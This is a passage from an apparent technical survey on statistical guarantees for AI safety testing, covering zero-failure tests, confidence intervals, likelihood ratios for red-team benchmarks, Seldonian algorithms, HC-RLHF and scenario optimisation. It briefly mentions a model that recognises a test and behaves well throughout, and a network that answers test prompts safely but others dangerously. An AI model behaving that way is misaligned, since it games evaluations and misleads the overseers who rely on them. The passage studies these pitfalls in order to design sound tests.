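*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies this calculation to a detector of machine-written text, where a violation is a false alert on a human-written document. To show at 95% confidence that the false-alert probability is below 0.1%, a tester must run the detector on 2,995 independent human-written documents and get no alerts. The tester has to fix both the detector and the number of documents in advance, since stopping when the results look good requires a sequential method.

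### The risk of rejecting a good model

The guarantee limits the chance that a bad model passes, but a good model can still fail often. Suppose a company requires an assistant to pass 2,995 prompts with no violations before release, which corresponds to ε = 0.1%. An assistant with p = 0.05%, half the tolerated rate, passes with probability 0.9995²⁹⁹⁵, or about 22%. At p = 0.01%, the probability is 74%. To pass 95% of the time, the assistant would need a p of about one in 58,000, which is 58 times lower than the tolerance.

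Industrial statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk, and the chance of passing a bad one the consumer's risk. They describe a test by a pair (n, c), where n is the sample size and c is the most failures the sample can contain for the batch to pass. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* explains how to solve for n and c after specifying how often a good batch and a bad batch should each pass.

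*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives an example for batches of 1,000 parts. Its plan, with n = 134 and c = 3, accepts a batch with 1% defective parts about 97% of the time and one with 5% defective parts less than 8% of the time. A plan with c = 0 could give the buyer the same protection by testing about 50 parts, but it would reject around 40% of the batches that are only 1% defective.

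The same trade-off applies to the assistant. Each plan below passes a model with p = 0.1% at most 5% of the time, so passing any of them gives at least 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%.

| Violations allowed | Prompts needed (approx.) | Chance of passing if p = 0.05% | Chance of passing if p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% | 99% |
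| 10 | 16,960 | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 22 | 31,410 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Allowing some violations helps because the observed rate in a larger sample is usually closer to p. With 2,995 prompts, the company expects about 1.5 violations from an assistant at 0.05% and 3 from one at 0.1%, so the two often produce similar counts. With 31,410 prompts, it expects about 16 and 31, and a cut-off of 22 separates them well. Distinguishing an assistant from one with twice its violation rate therefore takes about ten times as many prompts as the smallest valid test. For an assistant whose violation rate is a tenth of the tolerance, allowing a single violation is nearly enough.

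Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, nevertheless argue for allowing no failures. They study software that estimates customers' ages at shop checkouts, where the serious error is to let a minor through. In their method, the tester sets the age threshold just high enough that the software catches every minor in the test set, then counts how many adults it stops unnecessarily. One outlier can greatly affect the threshold. In their simulations, one extreme estimate raised it to 26.9 years in a set of 600 minors, while a set of 1,500 required only 25.1. They still prefer zero failures because it is unclear whether an allowance reflects a deliberate trade-off between the two kinds of error or just excuses bad items in the test set.

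That is a good reason to clean the test set. It is a weaker objection when the tester fixes c beforehand and enlarges n to match, because the allowed violations then have a definite meaning and the bound on p is as strong as before. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues also point out that their tests are easy to repeat, but repeating a failed test until the model passes would raise the chance of approving a bad model above δ.

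A developer can plan for this risk without weakening the guarantee. Wilson and Farrow (2019), in *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing*, average the chance of passing over the failure rates the producer considers plausible. If the developer thinks p is equally likely to be 0.05%, 0.01% or 0.001%, the average chance of passing is 65% with no violations allowed and 82% with three allowed. These beliefs affect only the choice of n and c. If they are wrong, the developer may waste money on a test that the assistant fails, but a bad assistant is no more likely to pass.

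### Measuring a rare failure rate

Showing that p is below a tolerance takes much less data than measuring p. *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* (McGrath and Burke, 2024) compares four common two-sided intervals for values of p from one in ten down to one in a million: Wald (the normal approximation from the central limit theorem), Clopper–Pearson, Wilson, and Agresti–Coull (a Wald interval with a few imaginary observations added). The paper judges each interval by its coverage (how often it contains the true p) and its relative margin of error (half its expected width divided by p).

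When a sample is likely to contain only one event, none of the four intervals performs well. With p = 0.01% and 10,000 observations, the nominal 95% Wald interval contains p only 63% of the time. Coverage is 92% for Wilson and 98% for Clopper–Pearson and Agresti–Coull. But the margins of error range from 1.5 to 3.3 times p, so the intervals are too wide to determine even the order of magnitude of p.

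McGrath and Burke recommend a relative margin between 0.1 and 0.5. Once the sample is large enough for a margin of 0.5, the four methods perform similarly, with Wilson slightly ahead. A margin of 0.5 requires enough observations to expect about 16 or 17 events, which is roughly 17,000 observations if p is 0.1% and 17 million if p is one in a million. The developer's 3,000 clean prompts are enough to show that p is at most 0.1%, but measuring a p of 0.1% to within half its value would take more than five times as many.

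Real trials can fall short of this standard too. In a large trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, 8 of 21,720 vaccinated people caught the disease after their second dose, a rate of 0.037%. McGrath and Burke calculate that at that rate and sample size, a Wald interval has only 89% coverage, while the other three have 95% to 97%. All four margins exceed two-thirds of the estimate.

Their ranking penalises coverage above the nominal level as well as below it, which suits estimation better than a safety guarantee. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for yes-or-no data from AI evaluations. For a guarantee, Clopper–Pearson is still safer, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that its intervals are only modestly wider.

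### How much a clean result should change beliefs

A confidence bound does not tell a reader how strongly a clean record favours one failure rate over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, studies this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Let p₁ be an elevated violation probability and p₀ = r·p₁ an acceptable one, where r is between 0 and 1. The likelihood ratio of n clean tests is

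Λ₀ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

The new odds of the elevated rate are the prior odds multiplied by Λ₀, so a small Λ₀ is strong evidence for the safer hypothesis. Kaur's main example is a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the harmful-request benchmark AdvBench, with p₁ = 0.1% and p₀ = 0.05%. The ratio is 0.77, which lowers the probability of the elevated rate only from 50% to 44%. The developer's 3,000 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.22, which lowers it from 50% to 18%.

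To multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ or less, the test needs about

n ≥ ln(1/τ)/(p₁(1 − r)).

With r = 0.5, halving the odds takes 138 clean prompts when p₁ is 1% and 1,386 when it is 0.1%. Reducing the odds to a tenth takes 458 and 4,602, respectively. Kaur derives τ from how bad it is to release an unsafe model compared with delaying a safe one. If releasing the unsafe model is 100 times as bad and the prior odds are even, τ should be 0.01, which requires 9,204 clean prompts when p₁ is 0.1%.

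Any limit on the number of tests therefore implies a failure rate below which a benchmark with no failures can't shift the odds by the required amount. Kaur assumes that no benchmark can exceed 100,000 independent prompts. With r = 0.5, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't halve the odds when p₁ is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For categories below this threshold, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

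The algebra is right, but where this boundary falls depends on the assumed budget. OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4 sampled about 700,000 items, and a sample of that size would move the boundary to about one in 500,000. The boundary also depends on r. The developer's 3,000 clean prompts shift the odds against an elevated rate of 0.1% by a factor of 20 if the alternative is a model that never fails, 4.5 if it is one that fails half as often, and 1.35 if it is one that fails 90% as often. The Clopper–Pearson bound needs no second hypothesis, so it stays at 0.10% in all three cases.

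Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed harm, which has the likelihood ratio

Λ₁ = (1/r)[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹.

With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₁ is 1.54. This is a larger shift than the clean result's 0.77, which is a factor of 1.3 in the other direction. At higher rates, the clean result gives the larger shift. For p₁ = 1% and p₀ = 0.5%, Kaur reports that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harm, measured by the logarithm of the ratio.

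This last comparison is easy to misread, because at those rates one harm also favours the safer model. The expected number of harms in 520 prompts is about five at the elevated rate and between two and three at the acceptable rate, so finding only one gives a ratio of 0.15. Kaur notes that one harm favours the elevated rate instead when p₁ is below about 0.27%. A clean result outweighs such a harm only when p₁ is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. At 0.2%, a clean result shifts the odds by a factor of 1.7 towards safety and one harm shifts them by 1.2 towards danger. Even this range depends on r. If the safer hypothesis is that the model never commits the violation, one genuine violation refutes it, which is stronger evidence than any number of clean tests can provide.

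All these ratios assume that the prompts are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them safely will probably handle the others safely too. Kaur estimates that if prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. A model that recognises the test and behaves well throughout is a more extreme case, because all of its safe answers may share a single cause.

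A test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones can overcome the limit on passive benchmarks. Kaur imagines a campaign by skilled attackers that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would shift the odds toward the model being acceptable by a factor of nine. That is as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would shift them if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These rates are illustrative, and measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires a model already known to be unsafe. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send, because they adapt each prompt to the previous answers.

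Kaur then applied the calculations to eight existing test suites, with sizes from 250 prompts (XSTest) to 2,100 (a subset of SafetyBench). Seven of the eight exceed the 299 prompts needed to bound p at 1% with 95% confidence, but none reaches the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model with p = 0.1% would show no failures on AdvBench 59% of the time and on StrongREJECT (313 prompts) 73% of the time. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. Detecting a drop in p from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability requires about 3,679 prompts for each model, and with the largest suite, the probability is only 59%.

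Kaur's audit assumed the harm rates and took only the number of prompts from each suite, so it does not assess the suites' quality. Two of the suites do not measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model should not refuse, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The conclusion that a few hundred prompts cannot support claims about rates of 0.1% or lower still holds, because it follows from the binomial formula.

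Zero violations on AdvBench would support an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the failure rate for prompts like those it contains, and a developer could easily publish this limit. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both the exact number of violations and the exact number of tests, which a reader needs to calculate the bound.

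## Held-out safety tests for trained models

The developer's 3,000 prompts test one finished assistant. A company that regularly trains new versions may also want a guarantee that its training procedure will rarely produce an unsafe model. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to build such procedures, called Seldonian algorithms after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

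The user supplies an error level δ and a function g that measures undesirable behaviour. A model θ is acceptable if g(θ) ≤ 0. For the developer's constraint, g(θ) = p(θ) − ε, where p(θ) is the model's violation probability. Let A(S) be the model that algorithm A returns when it receives the data S. The algorithm is Seldonian if

Pr[g(A(S)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ, with S drawn at random.

If many teams each collected their own data and ran the algorithm, we should expect at most a fraction δ of them to end up with an unacceptable model.

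The usual design has three steps:

1. Split the data at random into two parts, S₁ and S₂.
2. Use S₁ to train a single candidate model. Thomas and colleagues call this step candidate selection.
3. Run the candidate on S₂ and compute an upper confidence bound U on its g. If U ≤ 0, return the candidate. Otherwise, return the answer "no solution found". This step is the safety test.

If the developer never used the 3,000 prompts in training, they can serve as S₂. With ε = 0.1% and δ = 0.05, the assistant passes only if it has no violations, because a single violation raises the Clopper–Pearson limit to 0.16%.

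The framework counts "no solution found" as a safe outcome. This makes sense when the company can keep using its current model, but not when it has to deploy something new. An algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy the guarantee trivially, so a useful one must also produce models that pass its safety test fairly often. The algorithms of Thomas and colleagues therefore use S₁ to predict the bound that the safety test will compute, and search for the most accurate model predicted to pass. They double the predicted margin because optimistic predictions would cause frequent rejections.

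### Why the split makes the guarantee valid

The algorithm errs only when it returns a candidate whose true g is above zero. It returns a candidate only if U ≤ 0, so in every such case U is below the true g. Fixing S₁ also fixes the candidate. Because S₂ is independent of S₁, it is a fresh random sample for testing that candidate, and a valid bound U falls below the true g with probability at most δ. This is true for every possible S₁, so the algorithm's overall probability of error is also at most δ.

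This argument doesn't depend on how training works. The candidate can have any number of parameters, and the developer can try thousands of versions on S₁ before choosing one. Bad training leads to more rejections, but it can't raise the probability of returning an unsafe model above δ.

Choosing a model and testing it on the same data removes this protection. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 assistants that each violate the constraint on 0.2% of prompts, twice the tolerance, and that they fail independently. Each has a 0.25% chance of showing no violations on 3,000 prompts, but the chance that at least one shows none is 92%. If the developer retrains a failed candidate and tests it again on the same held-out data, the new candidate may depend on those data, and the chance of eventually returning an unsafe model can exceed δ.

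The guarantee limits how often the procedure returns an unsafe model, not the share of returned models that are unsafe. Suppose nine candidates in ten are just over the tolerance and pass 5% of the time, while the tenth has p = 0.05% and passes 22% of the time. In 1,000 runs, the procedure returns about 45 unsafe models and 22 safe ones. The error rate is 4.5%, which is within the guarantee, but two-thirds of the returned models are unsafe. A pass is therefore weak evidence of safety for a company whose training usually produces unsafe candidates.

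The split also leaves less data for the test. Thomas and colleagues put 20% of the data into S₁ and 80% into S₂. If the developer had only 3,000 prompts for both purposes, this would leave 2,400 for the test, and even with no failures the limit would be 0.125%, above the tolerance.

### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues tried the design on data from 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to predict a student's average grade in the first three semesters of university, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. Their g was based on the gap between the average prediction errors for men and women:

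g(θ) = |average error for women − average error for men| − 0.05.

The safety test pairs each woman in the held-out data with a man, as far as possible, and takes the difference between their prediction errors. The average of these differences estimates the gap in mean error between women and men. Since the gap could be positive or negative, the test computes two upper bounds, each with an error level of δ/2, where δ = 0.05.

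Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with gaps of 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. Linear regression with a penalty for the gap had a gap of 0.04 at one penalty weight but 0.26 at a weight ten times smaller, and users can't easily know the right weight in advance. Three versions of the Seldonian method had gaps between 0.01 and 0.03, with slightly higher squared errors than the standard methods.

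The Seldonian versions never returned "no solution found" in 43,303 runs, each of which left out one student and predicted that student's grade. Because any two runs used almost exactly the same data, together they provide little evidence about how often the method would fail on a new set of students.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Classifiers predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness, with 250 randomly drawn training sets for each data size. The Seldonian classifiers stayed below the permitted 5% failure rate for every definition and data size. Standard classifiers typically violated the constraints at all data sizes. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two algorithms designed for fairness, each failed under at least one definition. With little data, the Seldonian classifiers were sometimes less accurate and often returned no solution.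 With enough data, they consistently returned one and were about as accurate as the best alternatives.

The grade-prediction method relied on Student's t-test, whose bound is exact only if the sample average is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call such methods quasi-Seldonian. They accept the approximation because Hoeffding's inequality requires much more data. If prediction errors can lie between −4 and 4, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 190,000 pairs of students to certify a gap below 0.05, even for a predictor with no gap. In a simulated hiring problem, the version based on Hoeffding's inequality needed around 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more than half the time. The t-test version needed around 10,000, and its error rate stayed below δ.

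### HC-RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues brought this design to language models in 2025 with HC-RLHF, short for high-confidence RLHF. Like Safe RLHF, it starts from human comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, with separate labels for which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. The first set of labels trains a reward model and the second a cost model. If C(x, y) is the cost of answer y to prompt x, the cost model assumes that

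Pr[y₁ is labelled more harmful than y₂] = σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Candidate selection then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. Safe RLHF would require only that the average cost stay at or below a threshold τ. HC-RLHF uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

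average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

The factor K has two parts, one for the noise in small training batches and one for the uncertainty of the coming safety test. The first is 4 times the margin a t-test would use for the batch, and the second is twice the margin it would use for the safety test. With a batch of 128 answers, 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.5, so training has to keep the average cost about half a standard deviation below τ. The safety test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations.

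During training, a multiplier on the constraint rises while the constraint is violated, which increases the penalty for high-cost answers. The standard-deviation term also penalizes answers whose cost is far from the average, so by itself it discourages an unusually harmless answer as much as an unusually harmful one.

In the safety test, the finished candidate answers the held-out prompts and the cost model scores the answers. The candidate passes if the average score plus the t-test margin is no higher than τ.

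Chittepu and colleagues trained three small open models this way and compared them with versions trained by Safe RLHF. The first column of results below comes from the cost model, and the other two columns come from GPT-4o-mini's comparisons of answers to 100 new prompts.

| Model | Safe answers | More harmless than Safe RLHF (win / tie / loss) | More helpful than Safe RLHF (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
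| Qwen2-1.5B | 98–99% | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97–98% | 49 / 18 / 33 | 57 / 14 / 29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 46 / 25 / 29 | 55 / 15 / 30 |

The gains in helpfulness are fairly clear, but those in harmlessness are less certain. The Llama model's split was 46 to 29, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

In the first of two further experiments on the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with resampled training sets of 1,000 prompts, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and each had an average cost below the threshold on a large separate dataset. If the runs were independent, 30 successes would give a 95% upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate, just under the permitted 10%. But the test rejected no candidates, so HC-RLHF would have returned the same 30 models without it.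 The experiment therefore supports the pessimistic training but does not show whether the test can catch bad candidates.

The second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, with 72,000 training samples, 4,000 samples reserved for the safety test, and five thresholds from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. The experiment had only one run per threshold, so it shows that Safe RLHF can miss its target but not how often it does.

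### What the HC-RLHF guarantee covers

The guarantee limits only the average cost, and the cost model classified 1% to 3% of the answers in the table as harmful, which is above the developer's tolerance of 0.1%. HC-RLHF would need little change to limit the frequency of harmful answers instead. The tester could count the held-out answers with a cost above zero and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound. With 40 such answers out of 4,000, the 95% upper limit would be 1.3%.

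Using zero as the threshold is also a problem. The formula for the cost model uses only differences between costs, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the human labels equally well. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that raise the costs of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues leave them out. Without these terms, the labels don't make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful.

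*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, which has the same lead author, shows how much this can matter. Its cost model, trained with the same kind of formula, gave the starting model's answers an average cost of about zero but classed only 55% of them as safe. On such a scale, a threshold of zero requires only that the new model be no more harmful on average than the starting model. The "safe" shares in the table depend on the same zero point. Even with a well-chosen threshold, the guarantee covers the learned cost rather than actual harm, so any error in the cost model carries over to the guarantee.

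The theorem behind HC-RLHF assumes that the cost estimates are normally distributed. Thomas, who also worked on HC-RLHF, had warned in 2019 that a method relying on the t-test should not be called Seldonian on the assumption of normal data, because real data are only approximately normal. By that standard, HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian. If costs are moderate, the average of 4,000 scores should be close enough to normal for the error to be small. The error can be large if a few answers have enormous costs, because a sample that misses them underestimates both the average and the standard deviation. The t-test is unusable for yes-or-no violations because, like the normal approximation, it gives an upper bound of zero when the sample contains no violations.

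Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't need normality but does require costs in a known range. A cost model's score has no natural limits, so the tester would have to impose them, such as by counting every cost above 20 as 20. The bound would then apply to the average capped cost, which understates the harm of the worst answers.

Hoeffding's inequality also needs more data. Suppose the standard deviation of the costs is an eighth of their range. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the Hoeffding margin is 6.7 times the t-test margin, and matching the t-test would take about 45 times as many prompts. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Thomas and colleagues suggest as an improvement, would have a margin only 2.6 times the t-test's and, like Hoeffding's inequality, would not require normality. It seems the better choice for a model that is expensive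 to train but cheap to run.

### Methods from 2026

The newer *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* constrains the whole cost distribution during training, so it can give more weight to the most harmful answers. According to its cost model, 93% of Safe RLHF's answers were safe, compared with 88% to 97% for seven versions of the new method. The best version put all its weight on the worst tenth of answers. These figures are averages over three training runs, without a held-out bound like that of HC-RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates an answer.

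*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) directly limits how often fine-tuning a model on a new task weakens its earlier safety training. The method uses 5,000 prompts paired with safe answers, and allows the log-probability of the safe answer to drop by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the pairs. Counting the pairs that exceed this threshold gives a step function, which gradient-based training cannot use, so the method replaces it with a ramp that is never lower than the step. Keeping the average of the ramp below 5% therefore keeps the true share below 5% too. When an ordinary training update would break the limit, the method makes the smallest correction that avoids this.

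In one experiment, Qwen-3.5-4B was fine-tuned with this method to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with harmful examples making up half the training data. On 700 held-out harmful prompts, the model gave harmful answers 34% of the time, compared with 55% after ordinary fine-tuning and 35% before any fine-tuning on the task. Its accuracy on the task was 95.7%, compared with 97.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The 34% failure rate is compatible with the 5% limit because the limit concerns deterioration relative to the earlier model, which already failed on about a third of the prompts. The limit also applies only to the 5,000 pairs used in training. A developer who wanted a guarantee for new prompts could run a separate safety test after training with this method.

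*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far the deployed system may depart from an older model that is known to be safe, whereas a safety test can only accept or reject a candidate. The method calculates how many times more likely the new model is to give an answer than the old one, and caps this ratio at a number β. The resulting system is nearly identical to the old model when β is very small and close to the new model when β is large. To estimate how often each intermediate version would violate the constraint, the method reweights recorded answers from the old model by the capped ratios. It starts with a very small β and raises it as long as the estimated risk, with a correction for the finite sample, stays within the tolerance. In use, the system draws candidate answers and rejects some of them at random so that the rest follow the capped distribution.

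This avoids the all-or-nothing outcome, but it limits the violation probability on average over the possible calibration samples, whereas a Seldonian guarantee limits the share of samples that lead to an unacceptable model. An average limit of 0.1% would allow one calibration sample in ten to produce a system that fails on 1% of prompts, provided the other nine produced systems that never fail. Markov's inequality can convert an average limit into a Seldonian guarantee, but to claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.1%, the developer would have to set the average limit at 0.005%, which is 20 times stricter.

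## Bounds for solutions chosen on the same data

Data held out for a safety test can't be used to choose a better model. When examples are scarce, a developer may want to use the same sample to choose a model and bound its violation probability. The bounds for a fixed model don't apply when the sample is used for both.

Among the 1,000 unsafe assistants described earlier, each with p = 0.2%, at least one would very probably pass 3,000 prompts by luck. A developer who picked one that passed and applied the Clopper–Pearson bound would report with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.10%, half its true value.

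The 0.10% is based on how often one particular model would produce a clean record, but here the developer searched a thousand records for a clean one. Optimisation has the same effect without an explicit list of candidates. Garatti and Campi (2023) point out in *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* that an optimised solution tends to violate the constraint less often on the sample used to choose it than on new cases.

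### The union bound over candidates

If the developer fixes a list of M candidates before drawing the test prompts, the correction is simple. A candidate with p > ε passes n prompts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

Pr[some candidate with p > ε passes] ≤ M e^(−εn).

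Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With this many prompts, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every candidate with no observed failures has a true failure rate within the tolerance, so the developer can pick any of them.

For M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ln M is 6.9 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the developer needs about 3.3 times as many prompts as for a single candidate, or 9,904 instead of 2,996 when ε = 0.1%. With only 3,000 prompts, the limit for the chosen candidate is 0.33% instead of 0.10%, which is above the unsafe assistants' true rate of 0.2%. A million candidates require 5.6 times as many prompts as one.

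The bound doesn't require the candidates to fail independently, but it also gets no tighter when they are nearly identical. A thousand snapshots from the last hour of a training run may behave almost like a single model, yet the formula still adds ln 1,000.

Testing the chosen candidate on fresh data often takes fewer prompts than reusing the selection data. The developer could choose among the 1,000 candidates with one sample of 3,000 prompts and test the winner on another 3,000, using 6,000 in total. If the two samples are the same size, reusing the data saves prompts only when M is less than 1/δ, or 20 candidates in this example.

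### Infinitely many candidates

A model with adjustable real numbers has infinitely many versions, so ln M is infinite. Uniform convergence, a theory that Vapnik and Chervonenkis began around 1970, replaces M with the number of versions that the data can tell apart. The proof imagines a second sample of the same size. A version with a clean first sample and p > ε would probably have violations in the second. Only its behaviour on those 2n inputs matters, so the proof needs to count only the different patterns of violations that the versions can produce there. If Π(2n) is the largest possible number of patterns, and n is at least 8/ε, the probability that any version with p > ε has a clean record is at most

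2 Π(2n) 2^(−εn/2).

The VC dimension v is the largest number of inputs on which the versions can produce every possible pattern. When v is finite and n is larger than v, Π(2n) is at most (2en/v)ᵛ. This grows much more slowly than 2^(εn/2), so the bound becomes useful once n is large enough. For v = 10, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the bound requires about 29,000 tests.

This bound is almost useless for a large neural network because it has to hold for every setting of the network's parameters. Some setting may give memorised safe answers to all 3,000 test prompts and dangerous answers to everything else. It would pass every test with a p close to 100%, so no bound that covers every setting can be much lower. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and the union bound would require about 11 trillion prompts for a tolerance of 0.1%. Training may be very unlikely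 to produce the memorising setting, but a bound that ignores how training works has to cover it anyway.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach, a method from control engineering, accounts for how the solution was chosen. The designer draws N random cases and minimizes an objective function over the solutions that satisfy the constraint in every case. The theory gives an upper bound on the probability that the chosen solution violates the constraint in a new case.

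Suppose the assistant's developer adds a filter that takes ten measurements of each draft answer, combines them into a weighted score and blocks the answer if the score is 1 or more. The developer draws N dangerous answers at random from a large collection, then chooses the ten weights that give harmless answers the lowest average score while still blocking all N. A violation is a dangerous answer that the filter lets through, and p is the probability that a new answer drawn from the same collection is a violation.

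This problem is convex, which means that any mixture of two acceptable sets of weights is also acceptable and that the cost has no separate local minima. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved a theorem for all convex problems with d decision variables. If x* is the solution found from N independent cases, then

Pr[p(x*) > ε] ≤ the sum, for i from 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

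The right-hand side is also the probability that a fixed solution with p = ε has fewer than d violations in N tests. A solution optimised over d variables with no violations in the N samples therefore has the same upper limit as a fixed solution with d − 1 violations in N tests.

When d = 1, the sum has only one term, (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is the formula for a fixed model with no violations. The age-estimation test of Ivrissimtzis and colleagues has d = 1 because it fits a single threshold, set just high enough to catch every sampled minor. Let a be the age that the software's estimate exceeds for a fraction ε of minors. The threshold misses more than that fraction only if it is below a, which requires all N estimates to be below a. This has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. The tester can therefore fit the threshold to 600 minors and claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 0.5% of minors, just as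 if the threshold had been fixed beforehand.

Each additional variable increases the number of samples needed. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the ten-weight filter needs about 1,570 dangerous answers, compared with 299 for a filter fixed in advance. With 3,000 answers and the same δ, the limit on its miss rate is 0.52%. Higher confidence again requires relatively few extra answers. For ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁵, the filter needs 2,942, whereas an earlier version of the theorem required 8,675.

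### Support constraints

The number of variables matters because it limits how many sampled cases can determine the solution. A support constraint is a sampled case whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d support constraints, however large N is. For example, the narrowest strip that contains a random scatter of points has three variables (its slope, height and width), and three of the points determine it. The smallest disc around the points also has three variables, but two points at opposite ends of a diameter are sometimes enough to determine it.

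A problem is fully supported if it has exactly d support constraints with probability 1, as with the strip. For these problems, the theorem gives the exact probability. To see why, solve the problem using only d of the N cases, and let α be the violation probability of the result. This is also the solution for all N cases if none of the other N − d cases violates it, which has probability (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. Exactly one of the C(N, d) possible groups of d cases determines the full solution, so the probabilities for all the groups add up to 1:

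C(N, d) ∫ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ dF(α) = 1,

where F is the probability distribution of α and the integral runs from 0 to 1. This equation has to hold for every N from d upwards, and the only distribution that satisfies all of these equations is F(α) = αᵈ. Restricting the integral to values of α above ε then gives the binomial sum in the theorem. The distribution of the cases and the meaning of the constraint make no difference. Problems with fewer support constraints can only have a lower probability of exceeding ε, so for them the sum is an upper bound.

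### Wait and judge

Many problems have far fewer support constraints than variables. Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, let the designer solve the problem first, count the support constraints, and then calculate the limit. If there are k of them, the limit is ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

(δ/(N + 1)) × [the sum, for m from k to N, of C(m, k) tᵐ⁻ᵏ] = C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ.

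The 2016 theorem assumes that the problem is non-degenerate, meaning that the support constraints alone are enough to reproduce the solution.

In one example, Campi and Garatti drew 1,000 points in 100 dimensions and found the smallest sphere containing them. The problem has 101 variables, but only 28 points determined the sphere. At an error level of one in a million, the upper bound on the probability that a new point falls outside the sphere was 6.71%, compared with 15.17% from the older theorem. The true probability was 3.67%. In 500 repetitions, between 20 and 43 points determined the sphere, and the bound was correct every time.

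The designer can't just put k in place of d in the older formula. For k = 28, that would give 5.97%, which is valid only if the designer knew beforehand that there would be 28 support constraints. The correct limit must also allow for every other count that could have occurred, and its confidence level applies to the whole procedure, not separately to each count. At ordinary confidence levels, this allowance can cancel the benefit of waiting for the count. If the ten-weight filter is fitted to 1,570 answers with δ = 5%, the wait-and-judge limit is about 0.8% with four support constraints, 1.0% with six and 1.4% with all ten. The older theorem gives 1.0% in every case, so waiting helps only if the count is five or lower.

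If the designer removes one case and solves again, the new solution violates the removed case exactly when that case was a support constraint. The fraction of cases that are support constraints, k/N, is therefore an estimate of the violation probability, much like the failure rate in a test. In *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, Garatti and Campi (2019) showed that the true violation probability stays close to this estimate whatever the distribution of the cases, and derived lower and upper limits on it. According to *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox that computes both limits, only the upper one remains valid for degenerate problems.

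### Non-convex problems

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended this way of judging a solution to decisions that need not come from convex optimisation, or from any optimisation. They count the cases in a subset that is enough to reproduce the decision. Garatti and Campi then showed in *Non-convex scenario optimization* that the main wait-and-judge results hold without convexity.

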